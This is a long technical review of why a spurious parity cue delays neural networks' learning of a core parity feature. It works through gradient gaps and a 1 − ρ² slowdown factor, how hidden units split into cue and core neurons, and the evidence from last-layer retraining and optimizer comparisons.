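No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the timing experiments with high-degree parities. The claim that a parity cue delays learning of a parity core by an amount that depends on the cue's degree and agreement rate rests on the work of one group, with one default network and one default learning rate. The code for the datasets is public and the network is tiny, so a replication would take little coding or compute.

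Two later papers offer partial support. In the staircase experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues, a three-layer network relied heavily on the single-bit cue when trained with SGD, but did better with Adam. They compared test accuracy and decoded correlations rather than training times, so their result is consistent with the cue interfering with the core feature but doesn't measure a delay.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved in 2026 that a one-bit cue can suppress learning of a two-bit XOR when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. The network still relies on the cue after seeing as many examples as it would need to learn the XOR without the cue, and their simulations match the stages of training that the theory predicts. The proof is stronger evidence than a chart, but it covers a much smaller problem in which the cue's complexity can't be varied. It therefore can't confirm that simpler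 cues cause longer delays or that a cue nearly as hard as the core still does harm.

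## Why the cue is learned first and the core then slows down

Qiu and colleagues explain the delay in two parts. At the first training step, the gradient is larger toward the cue's bits than toward the core's bits, so the network learns the cue first. Once the network uses the cue to predict, the gradient toward the core shrinks by a factor that depends only on the agreement rate. A few lines of arithmetic for each part show that the second fits the measured delays much better than the first.

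### The first gradient step

The earlier hidden unit whose weights all equal 1 computes the majority vote of its n input bits (n is odd). Let active(x) be 1 if example x activates the unit and 0 otherwise. The unit's first gradient on the weight of bit i depends on the average of core(x)·xᵢ·active(x) over the training examples.

The probability formula splits this into a uniform average plus ρ times the uniform average of the same quantity multiplied by cue(x)·core(x). Here the second term contains core(x) twice, and the two copies cancel. With E for an average over uniformly random strings, the result is:

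training average = E[core(x)·xᵢ·active(x)] + ρ · E[cue(x)·xᵢ·active(x)]

The first term is the gradient for plain sparse parity with the core as the label. The second is ρ times the gradient for sparse parity with the cue as the label. So at the first step, the cue's only effect is to add the gradient term for a separate parity problem.

Both terms depend on how strongly a majority vote correlates with parities. Let ξₖ be the correlation between a majority vote of n bits and the parity of k of them. As in plain sparse parity, multiplying by xᵢ shortens the parity by one bit if bit i belongs to it and lengthens it by one otherwise, so the Fourier gaps are:

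- core gap = ½ · (ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1))
- cue gap = ½ρ · (ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1))

Qiu and colleagues prove these formulas for even degrees c and s, and write ½ρ as λ − ½. Their full version covers units with random weights of +1 and −1, whose signs determine whether a unit's weights on the relevant bits strengthen or weaken.

For 21 bits, ξ₁ is exactly C(20, 10)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.1762, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For larger odd k, the magnitude of ξₖ is exactly ξ₁ × C(10, (k − 1)/2)/C(20, k − 1), and the sign alternates from one odd k to the next. For example, ξ₃ ≈ −0.1762 × 10/190 ≈ −0.0093.

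| Degree k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξₖ for 21 bits | +0.1762 | −0.00927 | +0.00164 | −0.00055 | +0.00029 | −0.00024 |

The main parity example has a cue of degree 4, a core of degree 10 and an agreement rate of 0.9, so ρ = 0.8. The experiments used 20 bits, but the formula needs an odd number. For a unit with an output weight of 1, the gradients on the three kinds of bit are as follows.

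| Kind of bit | Part from the core parity | Part from the cue parity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cue | −0.00012 | −0.00371 | −0.00383 |
| core | +0.00015 | +0.00065 | +0.00080 |
| irrelevant | −0.00012 | +0.00065 | +0.00053 |

The cue bits differ from the irrelevant bits by 0.00436, about 16 times the core bits' difference of 0.00027. The minus sign on the cue bits doesn't weaken the signal, because a unit with a negative output weight moves in the opposite direction and increases its cue weights.

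By the inverse-square rule for sampling noise, the core's bits need roughly 270 times as many examples as the cue's bits. This ratio overstates the difference in training time, because gaps change as the weights move. Barak and colleagues observed that the gap tends to grow during training in plain sparse parity, which their theory doesn't explain. They also define the gap more strictly, by comparing the absolute values of the two coefficients. By that definition, the cue's advantage in this example is more than a hundredfold.

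Qiu and colleagues describe the cue's advantage as exponential in the difference between the degrees. This holds for long strings and low degrees, where the gap of a degree-k parity scales as n to the power −(k − 1)/2. For 21 bits and degrees 4 and 10, this scaling would give a ratio of 21³, or about 9,000, before the factor ρ. The exact ratio is 16 because the coefficients flatten out as k approaches half of n, so the cue's head start in a string this short is clear but not overwhelming.

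The core gap does not depend on λ. The cue adds the same amount to the gradient on the core's bits as to the gradient on irrelevant bits (the 0.00065 in the table), so it doesn't help or hinder the network in telling them apart. At the first step, the core's signal is therefore as strong as it would be without a cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar find the same for a one-bit cue and a two-bit core. While the network's outputs are still small, the core's weights grow slowly, but the cue doesn't suppress them. The delay has to come from what happens after the network starts to use the cue.

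### What the network predicts once it has the cue

Suppose the network has learned the cue and nothing about the core. Its best output is then a multiple γ of the cue, and γ depends on λ. The output γ·cue(x) has a margin of γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, so the average logistic loss is:

λ · log(1 + e^(−γ)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^γ)

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) = λ, so the loss is lowest when the network's confidence in the cue equals the rate at which the cue is right. The solution is γ = log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 2.20 at λ = 0.9 and 4.60 at λ = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues prove that no function of the cue's bits alone has a lower loss.

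The slope of the loss on an example determines how strongly that example influences the weight updates. Before training, the slope is 1/2 for every example. At the cue-only optimum, it has fallen to 1 − λ for majority examples and risen to λ for minority examples. With λ = 0.9, each minority example has nine times the influence of a majority example, but there are one-ninth as many of them, so the two groups have equal total influence.

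### The slowdown factor

This balance is exact for every string. Multiplying each string's probability by its slope gives:

- strings on which cue and core agree: (2λ/2ⁿ) · (1 − λ)
- strings on which they disagree: (2(1 − λ)/2ⁿ) · λ

Both products equal 2λ(1 − λ)/2ⁿ. The part of the network that hasn't learned the cue therefore gets the gradient it would get from uniformly random strings, where the cue is worthless, only weaker. Without a cue the probability times the slope would be ½/2ⁿ. The ratio of the two is:

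4λ(1 − λ) = 1 − ρ²

For the hidden units that are still free, the task is again plain sparse parity. The cue's bits are now irrelevant, and the whole gradient is scaled down by a factor of 1 − ρ².

| Agreement rate (λ) | Cue-only output γ | Core gradient compared with no cue | Time to make the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1× |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04× |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.2× |
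| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6× |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8× |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3× |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25× |

The last column assumes that training follows the same path more slowly, as happens when every gradient along the path shrinks by the same factor and the learning rate stays fixed.

A larger learning rate can only partly undo the slowdown, because the noise in each batch shrinks less than the signal. The variance of a single example's gradient depends on the average squared slope, which is λ(1 − λ) at the cue-only optimum and 1/4 without a cue. The cue therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², but it multiplies the squared signal by (1 − ρ²)². The number of examples needed to detect the core's signal through the noise rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), the value in the last column. So a fixed dataset that is just large enough for the core parity at λ = 0.5 would be about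 25 times too small at λ = 0.99. This is one possible reason many runs on fixed datasets never learned the core.

The reduction grows gradually as the network learns the cue. Let t be the difference between the slopes on minority and majority examples, which rises from 0 at the start to ρ at the cue-only optimum. By the same algebra, the core's gradient is multiplied by 1 − ρt, while the strength of the cue's gradient falls from ρ to ρ − t. At λ = 0.9, when t reaches 0.4, the cue's gradient is at 50% of its original strength and the core's is at 68%. When the cue is simple, t reaches ρ early, and the network then learns the core at the lowest speed for most of training.

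### The same factor under square loss

The slowdown does not depend on the logistic loss. If the network trains on the square loss ½(f(x) − y)² instead, its best cue-only output is ρ·cue(x), where ρ is the correlation between cue and label. Each example then changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, core(x) − ρ·cue(x).

The gradient for a free unit involves the training average of this error multiplied by some function g(x), such as xᵢ·active(x). By the probability formula:

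- training average of core(x)·g(x) = E[core(x)·g(x)] + ρ·E[cue(x)·g(x)]
- training average of cue(x)·g(x) = E[cue(x)·g(x)] + ρ·E[core(x)·g(x)]

Subtracting ρ times the second line from the first removes the cue terms and leaves (1 − ρ²)·E[core(x)·g(x)]. Without a cue, the result would be E[core(x)·g(x)], so the cue multiplies it by 1 − ρ², the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained.

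### Comparing both parts with the measured threshold

Qiu and colleagues suggest two causes for the threshold they measured near λ = 0.8, one of which is the crossover between the cue's and the core's initial gradients. The formulas for the two gaps give this crossover exactly.

| Cue degree (core degree 10, 21 bits) | Cue gap at λ = 0.9 | Cue gap ÷ core gap | Agreement rate at which the gaps are equal |
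|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0742 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.00436 | 16 | 0.524 |
| 6 | 0.00087 | 3.3 | 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 1.3 | 0.818 |

In the main parity example, the cue's gradient overtakes the core's at an agreement rate of about 0.52, yet between 0.52 and 0.8 the cue hardly impairs learning of the core parity. A crossover near 0.8 would require a cue of about degree 8. The crossover may well matter for cues nearly as complex as the core, but it can't explain the threshold in general.

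The factor 1 − ρ² fits better and has no threshold. It implies a slowdown of only 1.6× at λ = 0.8 that climbs to 25× at 0.99, much like the measured times. The agreement is only in shape, because the measured times include the period before the network learns the cue, when the core's gradient is near full strength.

A rough estimate can include the training before the network learns the cue. Suppose the core takes time T to learn without a cue, and the network learns the cue abruptly at some point before T. The rest of the core's progress then takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as long. At λ = 0.9, the total is close to 2.8T if the network learns the cue almost at once, 1.9T if it does so halfway to T, and under 1.4T if it does so at 80% of T. These figures match the trend that simpler cues cause longer delays. They fit less easily with the finding that cues almost as complex as the core slow the network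 substantially, unless the agreement rate is very high. At λ = 0.99, a cue learned at 80% of T still makes the total about 5.8T.

The second cause that Qiu and colleagues suggest is that gradient descent has trouble "unlearning" the hidden units that have specialized in the cue when λ is high. They show that if a unit's cue weights are so large that the cue's bits alone decide whether it is active, its average gradient on every core bit is zero, because what is left of the core parity is independent of the cue's bits. The factor 1 − ρ² doesn't account for these units, since it compares the gradient on a free unit with the gradient on the same unit when there is no cue. If many units specialize in the cue, the real delay should be longer than the delay in the table, especially in narrow networks.

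The slowdown also eases as the network learns the core. Suppose the network's output is the sum of a core part with margin γ_c and a cue part that stays at its best size for that margin. At λ = 0.9 the core's gradient starts at 36% of its no-cue strength, rises to 48% at a core margin of 1 and 58% at a margin of 3, and approaches 60%. In general it approaches the square root of 1 − ρ², which is still only 20% at λ = 0.99. This may be part of the reason why, at high agreement rates, the core correlation climbed more slowly even after it had begun to rise. The best size of the cue part meanwhile falls only to half of its starting value. (Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero as the core margin grows, but their own loss formula gives one half of log(λ/(1 − λ)).)

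### What the derivation assumes

The first part of Qiu and colleagues' argument describes one gradient step. To show that a network can go on to learn the cue, they use layer-wise training, adapted from the theorem by Barak and colleagues. This method takes one large step on the hidden weights, sets to zero those whose gradients are below average in size, freezes the hidden weights, and then trains only the last layer. Ordinary training doesn't zero weights this way. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to have proved what happens over a whole training run.

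The theorem's conditions are also far from those of the experiments. It requires a width of about 2^s·log(2s/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure, because only a small share of units start with a suitable pattern of signs. For a cue of degree 4 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 80 units. The same formula gives about 6,000 for a parity of degree 10, but networks with 100 hidden units learned the degree-10 core in the experiments. The informal statement of the theorem also has the number of examples growing as 1/λ, which can't be right near λ = 0.5. The cue's gap is proportional to λ − ½, so the number of examples needed must grow without limit as the cue becomes uninformative.

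The second part starts by assuming that one part of the network outputs exactly the cue-only optimum on every string and the rest outputs almost nothing. In the parity runs, the predictions matched the cue completely before the core correlation rose, which supports the assumption for that stage. But matching predictions only show that the output has the right sign, and the assumption also requires the right size. If the cue part is still growing, the size of its output, t, is below ρ and the slowdown is milder than 1 − ρ².

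There is also no proof that the remaining units are as good a starting point as they were before training. During the first stage, their gradient favored the cue's bits, and larger cue weights make a unit's activity less sensitive to the core. Qiu and colleagues describe the separation into a cue part and a core part as especially hard to prove.

LaBonte and Muthukumar provide some support. They describe the earlier analysis as limited to layer-wise training and give an end-to-end proof for their smaller task. When the share of minority examples doesn't shrink with the length of the string, they can only analyze an idealized single unit, assuming that its cue weight has settled and its core weight is still tiny. The loss then pulls on the core direction with weight 2λ(1 − λ), which is the same product before dividing by the no-cue value of ½. This weight is multiplied by log(λ/(1 − λ)) because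 the unit's output weight has grown along with the cue. The core's growth rate is therefore 0.40 at λ = 0.9 and falls to zero as λ approaches 0.5. This rate can't measure the delay, since a network without a cue (λ = 0.5) does learn the XOR. The model shows that a core weight can overtake a settled cue weight, but it has no proper baseline.

### Gradient starvation

An older account of the same kind of failure is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. It considers two features, one in every example and the other in only some, and argues that the frequent feature "starves" the gradient of the rarer one. Here, examples on which the cue and the core disagree are rare, but the core parity itself is not, since it determines the label of every example.

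*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general form of the idea, closer to the parity task. When a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies the examples containing that feature correctly, and their gradients shrink, leaving too little signal to learn the other features. The paper illustrates this with points in a plane and a ReLU network of 500 hidden units. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis, although a boundary using both axes would have been farther from the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this.

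Gradient starvation resembles the slowdown of the core parity in that majority examples contribute less to the gradient once the cue classifies them, but it differs in two ways. First, in the starvation example the quick feature is right on every training point, so the loss can fall almost to zero and the gradient nearly disappears. This corresponds to an agreement rate of 1, where the factor 1 − ρ² is zero. Below 1, the minority examples keep the loss above a floor, and the core's gradient is weaker but never vanishes, which is why online training eventually learns the core. Second, the paper's theorem applies to the final solution, where strengthening the stronger of two coupled features lowers the network's response to the weaker one, and doesn't cover how long training takes.

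That theorem also relies on a linear approximation in which the weights barely move from their starting values, so the network can only reweight a fixed set of features. This is a poor model for sparse parity, where the hidden layer still has to learn the core feature. Barak and colleagues point out that no fixed set of features the size of their small networks can fit all sparse parities, so the networks must have changed their features to learn them.

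*Gradient Starvation* also ties the problem to the cross-entropy loss, but the core parity loses the same share of its gradient under square loss. The paper's proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, still gives a testable prediction here. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which on the parity task would hold the cue part below its usual size and keep t low. If it held t at 0.4 when λ = 0.9, the core's gradient would stay at 68% instead of 36%. However, the cue's own gradient would not die out, so it would keep pulling free units toward the cue's bits.

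### The linear analysis of early training

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the first stage without assuming layer-wise training. The analysis builds on the result that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model of its inputs early in training. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a cue vector and random noise, and the network trains on the square loss. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues prove that the cue's contribution to the output grows steadily, at a rate proportional to the squared length of the cue vector times the number of majority examples minus the number of minority examples.

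With two balanced classes and two values of the cue, that difference is proportional to ρ. The cue then grows in proportion to ρ times its squared length, and the core in proportion to its own squared length. Each growth rate, like the Fourier gaps, is proportional to the feature's correlation with the label times a measure of how easily the network detects the feature. That measure is squared length in Yang and colleagues' model and a coefficient of the majority vote for parities. Yang and colleagues' model also has a crossover, and at λ = 0.9 the cue grows faster only if its vector is at least 12% longer than the core's.

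They also prove that, somewhat later in training, the core contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples if the minority groups are very small. Here R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the cue and the core. If the cue's ratio is a twentieth of the core's, the bound is about 0.07, so the network relies almost entirely on the cue.

These results don't transfer to the core parity, because a linear model of the bits can't represent a parity of degree 2 or higher. During the linear stage, a network could learn a one-bit cue, but not a degree-4 cue or any part of the core. The analysis explains well why a one-bit cue is learned first, but not how long the core parity takes afterwards, since the network must learn the core by changing its features, after the linear approximation no longer holds. The noise-to-signal ratio doesn't help explain this time either,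 because the bits of a parity carry no noise.

### Why a hint on the core's own bits can help

Barak and colleagues chose uniformly random strings because earlier work had shown that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs follow a more favorable distribution. Data with a spurious cue are also not uniform, so the cue could help the network learn the parity, depending on which bits the cue uses.

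The gradient on the weight of a core bit xᵢ measures how well the unit's on/off pattern correlates with the parity of the other core bits. For x4 in the degree-4 core x1·x2·x3·x4, this is the correlation between x1·x2·x3 and the unit's activity. If the unit takes a majority vote over 21 bits, the correlation is 0.0046 in size. If the unit already has large weights on x1, x2 and x3, so that it takes a vote among those three bits alone, the correlation rises to 0.25, more than fifty times as much, and x4 becomes easy to find.

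The low-degree terms in a threshold staircase help the network find the relevant bits. A parity has no such terms, and a cue on separate bits doesn't supply them. The cue draws weight onto its own bits, which doesn't make any core bit easier to find. For example, a unit that takes a majority vote of three cue bits has exactly zero correlation with the core parity x1·x2·x3.

If the cue is x1·x2·x3 and agrees with the label x1·x2·x3·x4 on 90% of examples, then x4 is +1 on 90% of them. Once the network has learned this cue, the gradient on free units falls to 36% by the same algebra as before, because the formula only needs the product of cue and core to be balanced. But the units that computed the cue already have weights on x1, x2 and x3, so their gradient on x4 is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, about 19 times what it would be for a fresh unit without a cue. Both kinds of cue remove most of the loss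 signal, but only the cue that shares the core's bits more than makes up for this loss, by increasing the gradient on the remaining bit.

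## Separate neurons for the cue and the core

The slowdown factor of 1 − ρ² does not account for hidden units that have specialized in the cue. The delay also depends on how many other units remain and on whether the specialized ones can switch to the core later. Qiu and colleagues examined this by plotting the weights of individual units throughout training.

### How the hidden layer divides

In the main parity example, the hidden units end up in two groups. Cue neurons have their largest weights on the cue bits, and core neurons have theirs on the core bits. A cue neuron's weights on the cue bits spike early, when the network learns the cue, and almost all cue neurons keep these large weights for the rest of the run. The network learns the core parity with the units that didn't spike early, and their weights on the core bits grow gradually and stand out much later.

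The starting weights probably determine which units become cue neurons. In the layer-wise training that Qiu and colleagues analyze, a unit can learn a degree-4 cue only if the signs of its starting weights fit, which is true of about one random unit in 16. Ordinary training moves the weights over many steps, so the share may be higher there. The plots cover random samples of neurons, so they don't show how many of the 100 units belong to each group.

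The neurons divide the same way in the staircase runs, even though the network learns the two staircases at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also found this division in a four-layer network trained on the harder staircase task. When they sorted the neurons in each layer, they found that core neurons connect mainly to core neurons in the layer below, and cue neurons to cue neurons. The cue and the core therefore have largely separate paths through the whole network.

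### Why a cue neuron gets no gradient toward the core

If a unit's cue weights are so large that the other bits never change whether it is active, then flipping two core bits, x1 and x2, in any training string doesn't change whether the unit is active. The flip also leaves the string's label and probability unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel in the core parity and the cue contains neither bit. If the network's output is also the same for both strings, their contributions to the gradient on x1's weight cancel, because x1 has opposite signs in the two strings. Every string has such a partner, so the average gradient on that weight is exactly zero. The same holds for every other core bit, as long as the core has at least two bits.

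This argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the network's output depends on a string only through the values of the cue and the core. Qiu and colleagues write the output as γ_s·cue(x) + γ_c·core(x), where γ_s is the cue margin and γ_c the core margin. This is reasonable before the network has learned any of the core parity, when γ_c is zero, and after it has learned all of it. In between, the network can give the two partner strings different outputs, and the cancellation is then no longer exact.

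The second assumption is that the cue bits alone determine whether the unit is active. Qiu and colleagues require the absolute values of the core weights to sum to less than that of any single cue weight. This isn't quite enough, because four equal cue weights cancel in the 6 of 16 patterns where two cue bits are +1 and two are −1, and the smaller weights then determine whether the unit is active. An offset as large as one cue weight removes these ties, provided the weights on the irrelevant bits are small too. A real cue neuron may therefore have a small but nonzero gradient on the core bits.

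Qiu and colleagues infer from their argument, not from an experiment, that cue neurons use up part of the network's capacity, so a very small network may never learn the core. Their construction builds a parity of degree k from k + 1 hidden units that share weights but have different offsets, so a degree-4 cue and a degree-10 core together need only 16 units. A network of 100 units has plenty of room by that count, although gradient training rarely finds a solution with so few units.

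Nobody has proved that the hidden layer divides in this way for general parities. The zero-gradient argument assumes that the cue already dominates a unit. It doesn't show that there are enough other units that the cue doesn't dominate, or that the two groups remain separate throughout training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar observed the same division in simulations of the XOR task but didn't prove it either. In their idealized model of a single unit, the core weight eventually overtakes the cue weight. This is hard to reconcile with the zero-gradient argument, which implies that the core weight shouldn't grow at all if the unit's weights on the irrelevant bits are also small. The model's growth rule comes from an upper bound in their proof, so it may overstate how fast such a unit learns the core.

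### Why the cue persists

The total weight of the cue neurons follows the decoded cue correlation. When the agreement rate is about 0.6, it falls during core learning, and at high rates it stays large in both the hidden and last layers. Qiu and colleagues found that the cue also persisted when they added regularization, a penalty on large weights.

Part of the reason is that the cue still lowers the loss after the network has learned the core. With the output written in terms of the two margins, majority examples have a margin of γ_c + γ_s and minority examples have a margin of γ_c − γ_s. The average logistic loss is:

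λ · log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − λ) · log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s))

Suppose the core margin is 3. A network without the cue classifies every example correctly, with a loss of 0.049. A small positive cue margin makes the network more confident on the majority examples and less confident on the minority examples. Because the majority is larger, the average loss falls. The table gives the cue margin that minimizes the loss and, in the last column, how much of the loss it removes.

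| Agreement rate (λ) | Best cue margin at core margin 0 | Best cue margin at core margin 3 | Limit for very large core margins | Loss removed by the cue at core margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.54 | 2.30 | 82% |

The best cue margin falls by about half at every agreement rate, so the halving can't explain why the cue fades at 0.6 and persists at 0.9. The last column fits the observations better. Removing the cue would barely raise the loss at 0.6, but would make it more than five times as high at 0.99.

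A penalty on large weights has little effect on this, because it keeps the core margin from growing and so leaves some loss that the cue can still reduce. Without a penalty, the gradient that would shrink the cue becomes very weak. At λ = 0.9, if the core margin reaches 5 while the cue margin is still at its starting value of 2.20, the gradient on the cue margin is about 80 times weaker than the one that built the cue. An oversized cue margin can therefore last a very long time.

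However, the loss formula describes only the output, and the decoded cue correlation also falls at λ = 0.6. If the cue neurons' weights had only shrunk, this correlation would have stayed high, because a refitted last layer could scale their outputs back up. Some cue neurons must therefore have lost the pattern itself. Plausibly, once their cue weights are small, other bits begin to affect when these neurons are active, so the cancellation fails and they start to pick up core bits.

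A persistent cue doesn't have to cause errors. With a core margin of 3 and a cue margin of 1.16, minority examples have a margin of 3 − 1.16 = 1.84, so the network still classifies them correctly.

The training method also affects how strongly the cue persists. In the staircase experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues, the decoded cue correlation was lower with Adam than with SGD. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates made networks rely more on the core feature on a range of datasets, including the parity task.

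### Retraining only the last layer

If separate hidden units encode the cue and the core feature, fitting a new last layer can remove most of the cue's influence without changing the hidden weights. This is the idea behind last-layer retraining, the subject of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The procedure is the same as for the decoded core correlation, except that the new last layer permanently replaces the original.

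*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* used last-layer retraining on image and text problems to compare the features that different training methods produce. Ordinary training gave features that were highly competitive with those from methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious cues. Strong regularization and long training generally didn't improve the features.

Qiu and colleagues compared the mean size of the output weights for each group of neurons before retraining the last layer, after retraining it on data with the original spurious correlation, and after retraining it on balanced data.

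| Task | Last layer | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Ratio, core to cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Parity | retrained on spurious data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity | retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase | retrained on spurious data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase | retrained on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

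With balanced data, the cue neurons are almost disconnected from the output. The loss formula predicts this, since the best cue margin at λ = 0.5 is zero. The ratios of 57 and 17 are imprecise because the weight of 0.01 is rounded. The parity ratio could be anywhere from about 38 to 114, and the staircase ratio from about 11 to 34. The ratios also compare only output weights, while a hidden unit's contribution to the output also depends on how strongly it responds.

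The improvement on spurious data is harder to interpret. It suggests that retraining reduces reliance on the cue even when the new data contain the same spurious correlation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using pretrained networks on two image datasets and two text datasets. They kept the total amount of data constant and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 (agreement rates from about 0.95 down to 0.5) in both the original training data and the last-layer data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training only when the last-layer data were better balanced than the original training data.

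The difference may come from regularization. Qiu and colleagues used a heavy penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero when they retrained on the training data, while Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty. The size of the weights is also an indirect measure of accuracy. Hill and colleagues' results are the better guide to what retraining on imbalanced data can achieve in practice, and they give little reason to expect a large gain.

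A few extra minority examples can still help a lot. Qiu and colleagues found that the first small amount of balanced data helped most, which also follows from the loss formula. While the core margin is near zero, lowering the agreement rate from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the best cue margin from 4.60 to 2.20, whereas lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the margin only from 0.41 to zero.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the hidden layer already contains, so it did little for the hard staircase task, where the hidden layer represented the core feature poorly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on realistic medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

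### The test on image networks

Images have no cue bits or core bits, so a network's hidden weights don't show which neurons belong to which feature. Qiu and colleagues used the two last layers they had refitted to compute the decoded correlations, and counted a neuron as a core neuron or a cue neuron if its weight in the corresponding fit exceeded a threshold. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the cue, they found 135 core neurons, 72 cue neurons and only 6 in both groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the numbers were 149, 134 and 12.

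Removing the 6 shared neurons from the Waterbirds network lowered the decoded core correlation from 0.83 to 0.78 and the decoded cue correlation from 0.83 to 0.82. Most of the information about each feature therefore lies outside the shared neurons.

The small overlap, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that the network has separated the two features, is about what two independent random selections would produce. The Waterbirds network had 1,622 active neurons before retraining. If 135 of them were chosen at random for one group and 72 for the other, the expected overlap would be 135 × 72 / 1,622, or 6.0 neurons. For CelebA, with 1,449 active neurons, it would be 13.8, slightly more than the 12 that Qiu and colleagues counted. The counts show that each fit relies on a small share of the neurons, but not that training keeps the two features apart. The parity plots are much stronger evidence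 for the split, because the weights on individual bits show directly what each neuron responds to.

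## Which network and optimizer choices change the delay

All the delays in the timing experiment come from one small network and one set of SGD settings. A different network or optimizer may learn the core parity sooner without being any less affected by the cue. For example, if a change halves the training time both with and without the cue, the cue still multiplies the training time by the same factor. To show that a change weakens the cue's effect, an experimenter has to train each version twice, once with the cue and once at λ = 0.5.

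In two later studies, Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on staircases, and Barsbey and colleagues compared learning rates on parities. Both used only an agreement rate of 0.9 and mainly report the networks' performance at the end of training, so they show which choices leave a network less dependent on the cue. That dependence is related to the delay but is not a measurement of it.

### Depth and width

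Qiu and colleagues state in a footnote that deeper networks behave like their two-layer network. The footnote doesn't give the size of the delay at each depth.

The slowdown factor gives some reason to expect the relative delay to stay about the same as layers or units are added. For any part of the network whose output is still near zero, the cue multiplies the whole gradient by 1 − ρ², however many layers or units that part contains. Adding layers or units can change how long the core parity takes to learn without a cue, but it can change the relative delay only through effects the factor leaves out, such as how many units the cue captures.

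The best evidence on width comes from sparse parity without a cue. Edelman and colleagues studied networks that learn from a fixed dataset, and describe how model size, dataset size, training steps and the number of random guesses can substitute for one another. A wider network starts with more random units, so it is more likely that at least one already leans toward the right bits. At λ = 0.9, a cue raises the number of examples needed to learn the core parity by about 2.8 times. If the same trade-off holds with a cue, extra width could replace some of the extra examples.

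It is unclear how much width matters in ordinary training, because the 100-unit networks of Qiu and colleagues learned the degree-10 core, even though the layer-wise theorem requires thousands of units.

Comparing the studies with a cue doesn't settle the question either, because their tasks and training methods differed along with their network sizes. Qiu and colleagues used 100 hidden units, Barsbey and colleagues used layers of 200 and Vasudeva and colleagues used layers of 20. Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits whose color was the cue, and larger networks sometimes did worse. At the least favorable learning rate, balanced accuracy was 73% for a plain fully connected network, 68% for an 18-layer image network and 56% for a 50-layer one. At the best rate it was 76%, 92% and 86%. Accuracy therefore depended more on the learning rate in the larger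 networks. These networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width or depth.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The finding that the cue persists under regularization doesn't show how soon the network learns the core feature.

Weight decay could lengthen the delay. A core weight grows only while its gradient is stronger than the decay, and it levels off where the two balance. While the gradient is still roughly constant, this level is proportional to the gradient. At λ = 0.9, the cue cuts the core's gradient to 36% of its usual strength, so the core weights would level off at 36% of the size they would reach without a cue. At λ = 0.99, they would level off at 4%. A decay rate that does no harm on plain sparse parity could therefore stop the network from learning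 the core at all. This prediction follows from the slowdown factor, and it would be easy to test by timing how long the network takes to learn the core at several decay rates, with and without a cue.

### Adam against SGD on the staircase task

Vasudeva and colleagues trained their three-layer network on the task with a one-bit cue and a degree-8 staircase as the core feature. The network used leaky ReLU units, which pass on 1% of a negative sum instead of cutting it to zero. They trained it on a fixed set of 10,000 examples for 80,000 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. They compared the optimizers at the lowest training loss that both reached, so that neither had an advantage from fitting the training data more closely.

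In the main result, SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy and Adam reached 97.9%. The decoded core correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam, and the decoded cue correlation was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam. The test examples seem to contain the same spurious correlation as the training examples, because a hidden layer with a decoded core correlation of 0.51 supports only about 76% accuracy on balanced data. If so, a network that output only the cue bit would score 90% on this test, and SGD did no better than that.

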